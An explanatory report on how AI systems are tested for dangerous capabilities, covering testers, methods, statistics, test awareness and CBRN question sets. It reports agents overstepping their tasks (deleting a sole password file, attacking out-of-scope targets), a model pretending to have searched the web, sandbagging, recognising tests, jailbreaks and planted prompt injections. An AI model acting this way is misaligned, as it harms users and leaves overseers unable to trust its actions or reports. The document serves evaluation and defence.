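# Who can test AI systems for dangerous capabilities: in-house tests, specialist tests and the institutions behind them

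## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and who carries one out?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of the systems tested are general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data. They can answer questions and write code, and when connected to software tools they can act as "agents" that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that train these models use the results to decide whether to release a model and how heavily to protect it. Governments use the results to learn what a new model might enable a criminal or a hostile state to do.

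Much of the testing covers attacks on computer systems and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Testers also look for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which is a system's ability to obtain resources, copy itself to new computers, keep running and adjust to obstacles without human help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists earning or seizing money and computing power among the abilities that could undermine human control. It describes the experiments so far as early evidence about separate components of such abilities, not as evidence that a current system could escape control altogether.

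The field is young. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers at twelve organisations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguished tests of what a model can do from tests of whether it tends to use its abilities for harm. The first government institutes date from the same year. Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, President Biden created the American institute by executive order. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

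### Ability, inclination and safeguards

Separate tests are needed to establish whether a model can do harm, whether it tends to, and whether its protections hold. OpenAI's Astra models, released in autumn 2026, have undergone all three kinds of test.

UK AISI tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building and expected to withstand every model of 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. UK AISI ran the models without the guardrails against cyberattack that the public versions have. Testers often ask for a model without safeguards when measuring ability, because a refusal would otherwise look like incompetence.

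Whether Astra would attack a network unasked is a separate question, about propensity (what a system tends to do unprompted) rather than capability (what it is able to do). UK AISI studied propensity by giving the earlier GPT-6 Astra a simulated security job with limits on what it could touch, and counting how often it went outside them. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that plants malicious code in software other people rely on) against targets outside the job's scope, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. UK AISI said one main weakness of the result was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

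Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to get past a model's refusals and filters. UK AISI times how long its own staff take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, though the institute could still jailbreak every system it tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from DSIT, the British science ministry. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the technical document that accompanies the release) reports that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, and that the company adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests in response. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

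Tests of a model's ability to cause harm and tests of its inclination to do so can give different results. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated dangerous tools and put them under pressure, for instance by making resources scarce. The models often picked the high-risk tool even though they could not have performed the harmful act unaided. Conversely, an obedient model may be able to give a malicious user expert help without being inclined to cause harm itself. A dangerous-capability evaluation is designed to detect that ability and will miss the kind of inclination *PropensityBench* found.

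### How a test proceeds

A test starts from a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and how. Without one, it is unclear what a high score means. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For example, a model's excellent explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to a lone amateur without centrifuges, but it may be of considerable use to a state that already has them.

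The tester next identifies the bottleneck, the obstacle on that route that the model might remove. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives the example of laboratory skill. If experts believe that a lack of hands-on skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, the test should measure how much the model helps with laboratory work rather than how well it answers textbook biology questions. Experts can choose the wrong bottleneck, and a model that fails to remove it may still help with a step that nobody tested.

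Testers cannot have people build a weapon, so they commonly use a proxy task, which is a harmless task that needs the same skills as the harmful one. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that testers have to support any claim about how good a proxy is with evidence and input from specialists in the subject.

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's full ability. They rewrite prompts, allow repeated attempts, train the model further on similar material (fine-tuning), or build "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. How much of this is appropriate depends on the threat model. For a novice attacker, UK AISI suggests taking prompts from recorded sessions with inexperienced users, whereas a well-resourced attacker calls for much more specialised work. If testers tune their methods on the same tasks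 they later score, the result will overstate the model's ability, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

A raw score alone doesn't show uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with a model than with tools already available, such as a search engine. Marginal risk is the additional danger that results from uplift. In the simplest case, it is the number of people who would try, multiplied by the rise in each one's chance of success and by the harm a success would do. If a model raised that chance from 1% to 3% (invented figures), it would triple the risk from that group. But if those people couldn't get the materials, their real chance of success would barely rise, however much better they did on the test. Uplift studies help estimate the rise in the chance of success, but estimates of the number of people and the harm rely on intelligence-gathering and judgement.

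A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. A typical one is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use CBRN weapons. Such a threshold is difficult to translate into a test score. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural reference point, since if a novice using a model does far worse than an expert, the task is probably still a bottleneck for novices. This comparison is becoming less useful on written tests. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on a set of virology questions of 22% for human experts and about 41% for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Once a model outscores experts on a written test, the comparison no longer offers reassurance, and testers need a more demanding kind of test to measure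 how much the model would help someone in the real world.

In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, hold it back, add protections or test further. A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, and released it with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers separate the people who run the tests from those who make the release decision, which reduces the pressure of a launch date on the testers.

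### The main kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum sorts assessments by purpose. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that its developer has already judged safe, a bottleneck assessment looks for one critical ability, and a threat simulation runs through a large part of an attack. Several methods serve these purposes. From the cheapest and least realistic to the most expensive and most realistic, they run roughly as follows:

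1. Question sets: the model answers written questions on, say, virology or hacking, and software grades the answers, so that testers can cover many topics in days.
2. Agent tasks: the model gets tools and a computer to work on, and has to finish a job of many steps, such as finding a hidden file on a target machine.
3. Expert red-teaming: specialists play the attacker and probe the model in open-ended sessions, which goes deeper but covers fewer topics, usually with one try at each scenario.
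4. Uplift studies: researchers give the model to one group of people and only ordinary tools to another, and compare how the groups do on the same harmless task.
5. Threat simulations: people, or the model alone, work through a long stretch of an attack from end to end, with safe stand-ins for the dangerous parts.

The boundaries between these kinds of evaluation are loose. A threat simulation often uses an uplift study as its method, and UK AISI, more than the Forum, treats agent tasks as a separate kind.

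Which of these a model gets depends on cost. In the scheme that UK AISI has described, automated tests come first, and a surprising or worrying result leads to one to two weeks of partly manual work. Full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks, follow only if that work also raises concern. The scheme is sensible, but it relies heavily on the automated tests. If a question set misses an ability, nobody runs the study that would have found it, and AISI itself says it is an open question how far results at one level can stand in for results at the next. In biology, for example, trials of written planning and trials of bench work have given different results.

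Realistic tests can also misstate the danger. The organisers of a threat simulation give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, so the danger looks larger than it is. A test with few participants can miss a real effect, which makes the danger look smaller than it is.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

When a model completes a task, the tester knows that it can, but a failure shows only that this attempt, with these prompts and tools, did not get the model to do it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests therefore establish a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. One of their examples is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. After another team built better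 scaffolding around the same model, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that came out of a meeting of more than 100 scientists and officials, states more generally that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". One of its examples is a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the system was released. The 2026 edition repeats the statement about current tests almost word for word.

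Successes, too, hold only for the conditions of the test. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error on Zero Energy gave the Astra models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. A real attacker would also have to get into the network first and outpace any security team on watch. The result therefore shows that the models can take over a simulated network from a foothold inside it, though UK AISI thinks they can probably do more.

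The Frontier Model Forum holds that a negative result from a well-made test can show that risk is acceptably low, provided that the tester leaves a margin for better techniques and assumes the finding will go out of date. Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic, but they accept that tests for misuse by people need to find only what the relevant attackers could get out of a model, rather than everything it could do. They doubt that current tests meet even this standard. A testing team that can turn off a model's safeguards and fine-tune it might well get more out of it than an amateur could, but that advantage disappears if someone steals the model or if the attacker is a state.

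This argument does not apply to a model acting on its own. A human attacker's skill does not limit what the model can do, and it might use abilities that the testers never found, or do badly on the tests on purpose ("sandbagging"). In 2025 the Forum did not think spontaneous sandbagging was yet a significant risk. That judgement looks less secure now, since OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, though a model can recognise a test without cheating on it. A negative result therefore deserves more weight when the worry is a novice with a chatbot than when it is ARA.

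### The four kinds of tester

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and controls its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so it has the fullest access for testing. It can test versions from partway through training, remove refusals, fine-tune the model at will and examine its internal workings as it runs. Large developers have assessment teams, mostly separate from the teams that build the models, and hire outside specialists when they lack the expertise themselves. The developer also decides whether to release the model. It is not an independent tester, because it is assessing its own work.

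A deployer builds a product or workflow on a model, often one that someone else trained, and is usually much worse placed than a developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who get no access before release, and most deployers of commercial models are in about that position. They see the model with its guardrails on, which can hide its capabilities, and rate limits may keep them from running enough trials for a reliable estimate. Deployers of downloadable models have the weights but rarely have weapons specialists. A deployer can normally restrict or withdraw only its own product.

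Third-party evaluators are private or non-profit bodies that test models they did not build. Skilled staff are their main asset. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports tests against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Success on the easiest group of challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra. Third-party evaluators are weakest on access to the models. Charnock and colleagues find that outside testers often get only "black-box" access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not look inside, and that they get days more often than weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators work by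 agreement with the developer and have no power of their own to demand more time or access.

Government institutes such as UK AISI and the American centre CAISSI can draw on colleagues in the security services and on state secrets, which private testers mostly cannot. Developers frequently give CAISSI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings, as it announced in May 2026, when it was called CAISI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes those agreements as voluntary. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither institute has direct regulatory powers, so they can report that a model is dangerous but cannot themselves order a company to hold it back.

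## What can an organisation test on a system it runs itself?

An organisation can test a system with its own staff if three conditions hold. The staff must be able to tell a correct or harmful result from an incorrect or harmless one. The test material must be safe enough that a leaked copy would spoil the test but wouldn't help anyone cause harm. Everything the system does during the test must stay inside computers and accounts that the organisation owns.

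A company whose AI agent sorts customer emails can put a fake email in a test mailbox, with instructions to forward the customer list, and check whether the agent sends it. Anyone on the staff can read the result, the fake email is harmless, and the company owns the mailbox. By contrast, few companies employ anyone who could judge a model's advice on altering a virus, and both the questions and the answers may be hazardous.

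Most tests that meet these conditions measure how a system behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The main capability that an ordinary organisation can measure for itself is how well a system performs long software tasks.

### Keeping to the authorised task

AI agents sometimes finish a job but do damage along the way. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 scenarios to measure this in agents that write and manage code. In one, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the passwords to a live database. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products deleted the password file.

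The procedure is simple enough for any organisation with a software team:

1. Write down, before the run, which actions the task authorises.
2. Place tempting files, accounts or tools just outside that limit.
3. Give the agent an ordinary request that it can complete without crossing the limit.
4. Record every command and every file the agent reads or changes, including actions through its built-in tools, which a log of typed commands would miss.
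5. Have a program check the record for forbidden actions.

An agent can also overstep its authority by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counts it as overreach when an agent helping with a trip budget looks through someone's bank activity, if the task never called for that. Testers can base realistic scenarios on real incidents, as *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) did with 44 cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

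The wording of the request strongly affects whether an agent oversteps. Qu and colleagues tested the coding agent Claude Code on paired scenarios. It never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it did in 17.1% of runs when they removed that passage and changed nothing else. Users rarely list what is off limits, so 17.1% is probably closer to the rate in real use.

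OpenAI built a test of this kind after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The test measured how often models went beyond the authorised target when given difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for Astra. But in UK AISI's simulated security job, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in more than a quarter of runs. The scenarios differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a rate of 0% on one set of scenarios guarantees little about another. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

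### Planted instructions and confidential data

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who can't talk to an agent directly hides instructions in a document, web page or email that the agent will read. To test for it, staff pick a normal task, a harmful action and a place where an outsider could write something. They plant instructions for the action there, run the task and check the agent's log for the action.

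Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran such a test as a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

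The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't. Even a rate of 0.5% is not very reassuring, because successes came at a steady pace throughout the contest, and a skilled attacker who can keep trying would expect to succeed about once in 200 attempts.

Newer models do not reliably do better. In *INFUSE* (2026), another test of planted instructions, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, and an agent that stops early has less chance to do harm. Testers should therefore also check that the agent finished the legitimate task.

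Staff can test for leaks of confidential data in a similar way. They put an invented secret where the system can reach it but the user shouldn't see it, try to extract it, and search every output for the exact string and disguised versions of it. OpenAI (2025) hid passwords in models' instructions and found that its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored a perfect 1.000 on one set of attacks. In another exchange, Opus 4's reply identified the trick and refused to reveal the password, but included the password in the explanation. A grader that looked only for a refusal might have passed that reply. For a company's own product, it is often more useful to log in as one customer and ask for another's records.

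### Honest reports and refusals

An agent may claim to have run a check that it never ran. Staff can test for this by giving the agent tasks in which some part is impossible or will fail, then comparing its final report with the log of what it did. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a case of "calculator hacking" at OpenAI, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A user who saw only the answer would have been unlikely to notice.

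An organisation can also test in-house whether a model refuses clearly harmful requests, because staff can see whether it agreed to help plan an attack without knowing whether the plan would work. Testers word each request in several ways and try it over several turns of conversation. They include harmless requests that sound similar, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

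Anthropic and OpenAI ran tests like these on each other's public models in the summer of 2025, so each company's models were also tested by an outsider. In Anthropic's tests, described in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), one AI model played the users and another scored the results, over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. When their instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with drug recipes, bombs and terrorist attacks, usually after a simple direct request. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious, but o3 got a high score for refusing when it shouldn't have in about 4% of the conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

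Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Only clear differences between models are informative. An organisation that reuses the same prompts can therefore compare this year's model with last year's, but it can't treat the score as a rate of harm.

### Long software tasks

An organisation can test an agent's software competence on work its engineers have already finished. It restores the code to its earlier state, gives the agent the original request and a budget of time and money, and checks the agent's code with tests the agent hasn't seen. An engineer who knows the code then reviews the result. Grouping the tasks by how long they took a person shows roughly how long a task can be before the agent starts to fail. Private tasks are better than published ones, which may have been in the model's training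 data.

Someone also has to read the failed runs, because a missing password or a broken test machine can make a capable agent look incompetent. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, underestimating an agent is riskier than overestimating it. Successful runs need reading too. Qu and colleagues point out that standard coding tests score only whether the software works at the end, so an agent could destroy a company's passwords while doing the task and still pass.

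### What a developer can test and what a deployer can

Developers can run all these tests on versions of the model that deployers rarely get: one with its safeguards off, a fine-tuned one, and checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Developers can compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rise from 20% to 80% over its training.

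A deployer usually gets only the served model, but it can test that model together with its own product's tools, data and permissions, and many faults arise from the combination. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its task in 1.1% of runs inside one agent product and 27.7% inside another, a difference that testing the model alone could not have shown. OpenHands, the product with the lowest rates, stops to ask before continuing, while the other three products are more permissive by default.

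Suppose a hospital gives an agent access to a shared mailbox and permission to cancel appointments. Anyone can write to the mailbox, so a planted email might cause the agent to cancel a patient's operation. The model's developer doesn't know that the agent has both this access and this permission, but the hospital does and can try the attack on a copy of its booking system.

The surrounding product can also make a model safer than it is by itself. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai, its consumer site, than through the programming interface without them. A company that builds on the interface doesn't get those instructions unless it writes its own. Bowman and colleagues caution that many of their findings won't apply to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters.

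A deployer can't easily tell whether a good result came from the model or from a filter around it. If the developer later changes either, the result may no longer hold, so the deployer has to repeat its tests after each update.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose staff run an agent 300 times and see no failures. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the staff can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

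A failure rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to show that. The staff would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, and about three million to bring it down to one in a million. An organisation might tolerate a 1% rate of clumsy summaries, but hardly a 1% rate of deleted databases.

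Repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent. Ten scenarios run 30 times each also make 300 runs, but if the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the staff have closer to ten observations. The bound for ten clean observations is about 26%.

### Why test runs are rarely a sample of real use

The rule of three also assumes that test runs resemble future use, which they seldom do. Williams and colleagues note that testers tend to choose prompts that are difficult or likely to cause failures, and that a test suite may miss whole kinds of use. Difficult prompts make failures look more common than they are, and gaps in coverage hide failures. Attackers are another problem because they look for the weakest point rather than picking one at random.

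An organisation with records of real use can run tests that are closer to real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how often it would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

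They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the method's predictions with those from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Among the comparable cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5-series release to the next, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 92%, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, averaged over all 20 kinds, the method was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, which they forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed at 35.2. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the live product.

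Agents are harder to replay, because their actions change files and websites outside the conversation. OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the responses of the agents' tools, using the original records and a copy of the code. When a model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A deployer could replay its own recorded conversations with a new model before switching to it, if its privacy terms allow this. Organisations without records can use public conversations, but the forecasts are less accurate. Forecasts from one public collection were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. Both methods tend to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not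 turn up in a simulation of one million.

Some failures are too rare or dangerous to wait for, so testers may have to rely on warning signs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models on 29 smaller tests of harmful motives, dangerous abilities and evasion of monitoring. The combined scores correlated strongly (r = 0.84) with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases, meaning that they completed a harmful goal without the monitor noticing. The correlation was weaker (r = 0.57) for individual scenarios. This suggests that smaller tests can help rank models, but the study compares one set of tests with another, so it can't give a failure rate for real use.

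### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. Li and colleagues, from the research programme LASR Labs and UK AISI, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

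Some tests are much easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the giveaways were obvious, such as exam-style questions. It labelled replayed conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real conversations.

Both experiments asked the model to judge, so they don't show that it would think about testing unprompted, but some models do. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. Such counts probably understate the problem, since Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of being evaluated is significant and "not always verbalized".

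A model's recognition that it is in a test can bias the result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of a security incident at UK AISI, explains that a model which believes its surroundings are simulated may take harmful actions it would avoid in reality. A model that realises its behaviour is being tested may behave better than usual. Testers therefore can't correct for the bias just by adding a safety margin to the score.

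It is still unclear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. On present evidence, recognition is a good reason to distrust a clean result on propensity, but not to discard it.

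In-house testers have the advantage of being able to copy their own working environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) used records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code as a comparison, to separate the model's suspicion of the task from its suspicion of an artificial setting. If a task would make the model just as suspicious in real use, the suspicion does not make the test less representative.

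### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging matters most for capability tests, because a low score may lead a developer to apply weaker safeguards. Models can sandbag when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' scores on a general-knowledge exam and then asked the models to hit a lower target score. Several commercial models did much worse, and models that were better at following instructions and reasoning were more prone to sandbagging.

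Hints about the consequences of a high score can have a similar effect. Coding tests seem less affected. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models stated in their reasoning that they would do badly and then wrote correct code, which is mildly reassuring for tests of software competence. Much of this evidence comes from models that researchers had told or nudged to underperform, so it shows more about whether models can underperform deliberately than about how often they do so unasked.

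As a simple check, any organisation can ask a system the same harmless questions twice, once plainly and once with a note claiming that they belong to a dangerous-capability evaluation, and see whether the score falls with the note. *Propensities Please* (2026) used this method on a model instructed, for the study, to hide its abilities in such evaluations.

Another check looks for scores below chance. A model that knows nothing should get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing, so one that scores well below 25% must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. This check failed on small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026). When told to underperform, the models favoured one position in the list of options instead of avoiding correct answers. A score near 25% therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

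Developers have more ways to look for hidden ability because they hold the weights. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites earlier work that recovered hidden ability by adding random noise to a model, and fine-tuning may also reveal it. Developers can also practise on models deliberately trained to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of a set of five models to underperform on certain tests and made the rest decoys, and a second team had to identify which were which. Most deployers of commercial models can't use these methods. They also need them less when testing how their own product behaves, because hidden ability would most distort the decision about how heavily to protect the model itself, which the developer makes.

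## Why do chemical and biological tests need specialists?

Anyone who hasn't grown a virus will struggle to tell good advice on doing it from bad. Tests of whether an AI system can help with chemical or biological weapons therefore depend on people with laboratory experience. These specialists decide what to test, write the questions, grade the answers, measure how well humans do and judge what a score means for risk. They need to do some of this work only once. After they have written a set of questions with an answer key, a developer's own staff can use it to test every new model.

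### What the specialists contribute

Testers first have to choose which bottleneck in an attacker's work to test. Meta relied on specialists for this when it tested Code World Model, a programming model that anyone can download. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta worked with an outside organisation, Frontier Design Group, and other experts to identify the laboratory work an attacker would need to do to obtain, produce and process a dangerous organism or toxin. They then matched this work to "proxy agents", which have similar properties to the real agents but less potential for harm. If a proxy is much easier to handle than the real agent, the test measures the wrong thing, and only someone who has worked with such organisms is likely to notice.

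Test questions also need to be ones that a search engine can't answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. Novices with internet access but no AI got only 5.1% right. On two public question sets, a few participants found the questions in full online, which is a good reason to keep sets like the VCT private.

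Multiple-choice answers can be graded with an answer key, but somebody has to read a long written plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran on an unreleased model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in subjects such as terrorism graded each attack plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. When their scores differed widely, another expert joined them. The study needed 67 experts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could save money by doing a first round of grading for humans to check. However, a plan can read well and still fail because of one wrong step, and an AI grader may make the same mistake as the model that helped write the plan.

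Specialists also provide the human baseline. For the VCT and similar sets, experts had 15 to 30 minutes to answer each question, which they hadn't seen before, and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. On the VCT they averaged about 22%. This baseline reflects experts working alone under time pressure, and they would presumably have done better with a week and a colleague's help.

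The least settled part of the work is deciding what a score means for risk. Specialists have to judge which obstacles the tested skill would remove and which would remain.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Much of what a laboratory biologist knows is tacit, meaning people learn it by watching and practising and can't fully put it into words. A recipe can say to knead dough until it is elastic, but a beginner who has never felt elastic dough won't know when to stop. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives two laboratory examples: keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

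A written test can cover only the knowledge that someone has put into words. Question-writers get closer to testing the rest by describing a failed experiment and asking what probably went wrong, since the answer tends to come from experience. Some questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) also include images. But a correct answer shows only that the model can advise someone who asks the right question. A novice may not realise that anything has gone wrong, or may lack the manual skill to follow the right advice.

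### Expert-written question sets

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety developed the VCT. Each question in the multiple-response version lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies exactly which ones are true. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

This scoring explains why virologists do so badly on a virology test. Suppose a question has five independent statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. The scoring also widens the gaps between test-takers. When Götting and colleagues published the VCT in 2025, they reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, outperforming 94% of the expert virologists in the comparison. Under the same assumption, o3 would judge each statement correctly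 about 85% of the time. It was clearly better than the experts, but by less than a score twice as high would suggest.

By 2026, models that anyone could download also scored higher than the experts. Meta ran the 101 text-only VCT questions on Code World Model and three other downloadable models. All four scored above the experts' 22%, though Code World Model's lead, at 23.8%, was within the margin of error. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related set of questions about working with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a priority, the experts scored 31% and the best of the four models scored 48.1%.

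Meta's assessment shows how much a developer can do with questions that specialists have already written. Its staff ran public question sets, private sets from SecureBio and two private sets developed with outside experts. For one of those two, specialists wrote 60 full laboratory protocols covering 15 proxy agents and turned them into 400 multiple-choice questions that, for instance, ask the model to correct a sequence or find a missing step. Meta also tried giving the models different instructions, reported the best results, and provided software tools on some tasks.

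Code World Model generally scored at or below the level of the other three models, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the existing risk. But all three of those models beat the expert baseline on all three SecureBio tests in the assessment. If one of them was already dangerous, a new model that is no worse could be dangerous too. Meta also didn't fine-tune the model for harmful use, because it assumed an attacker who isn't an expert in developing language models. Because the weights can be downloaded, however, one capable person could do the fine-tuning and share the result.

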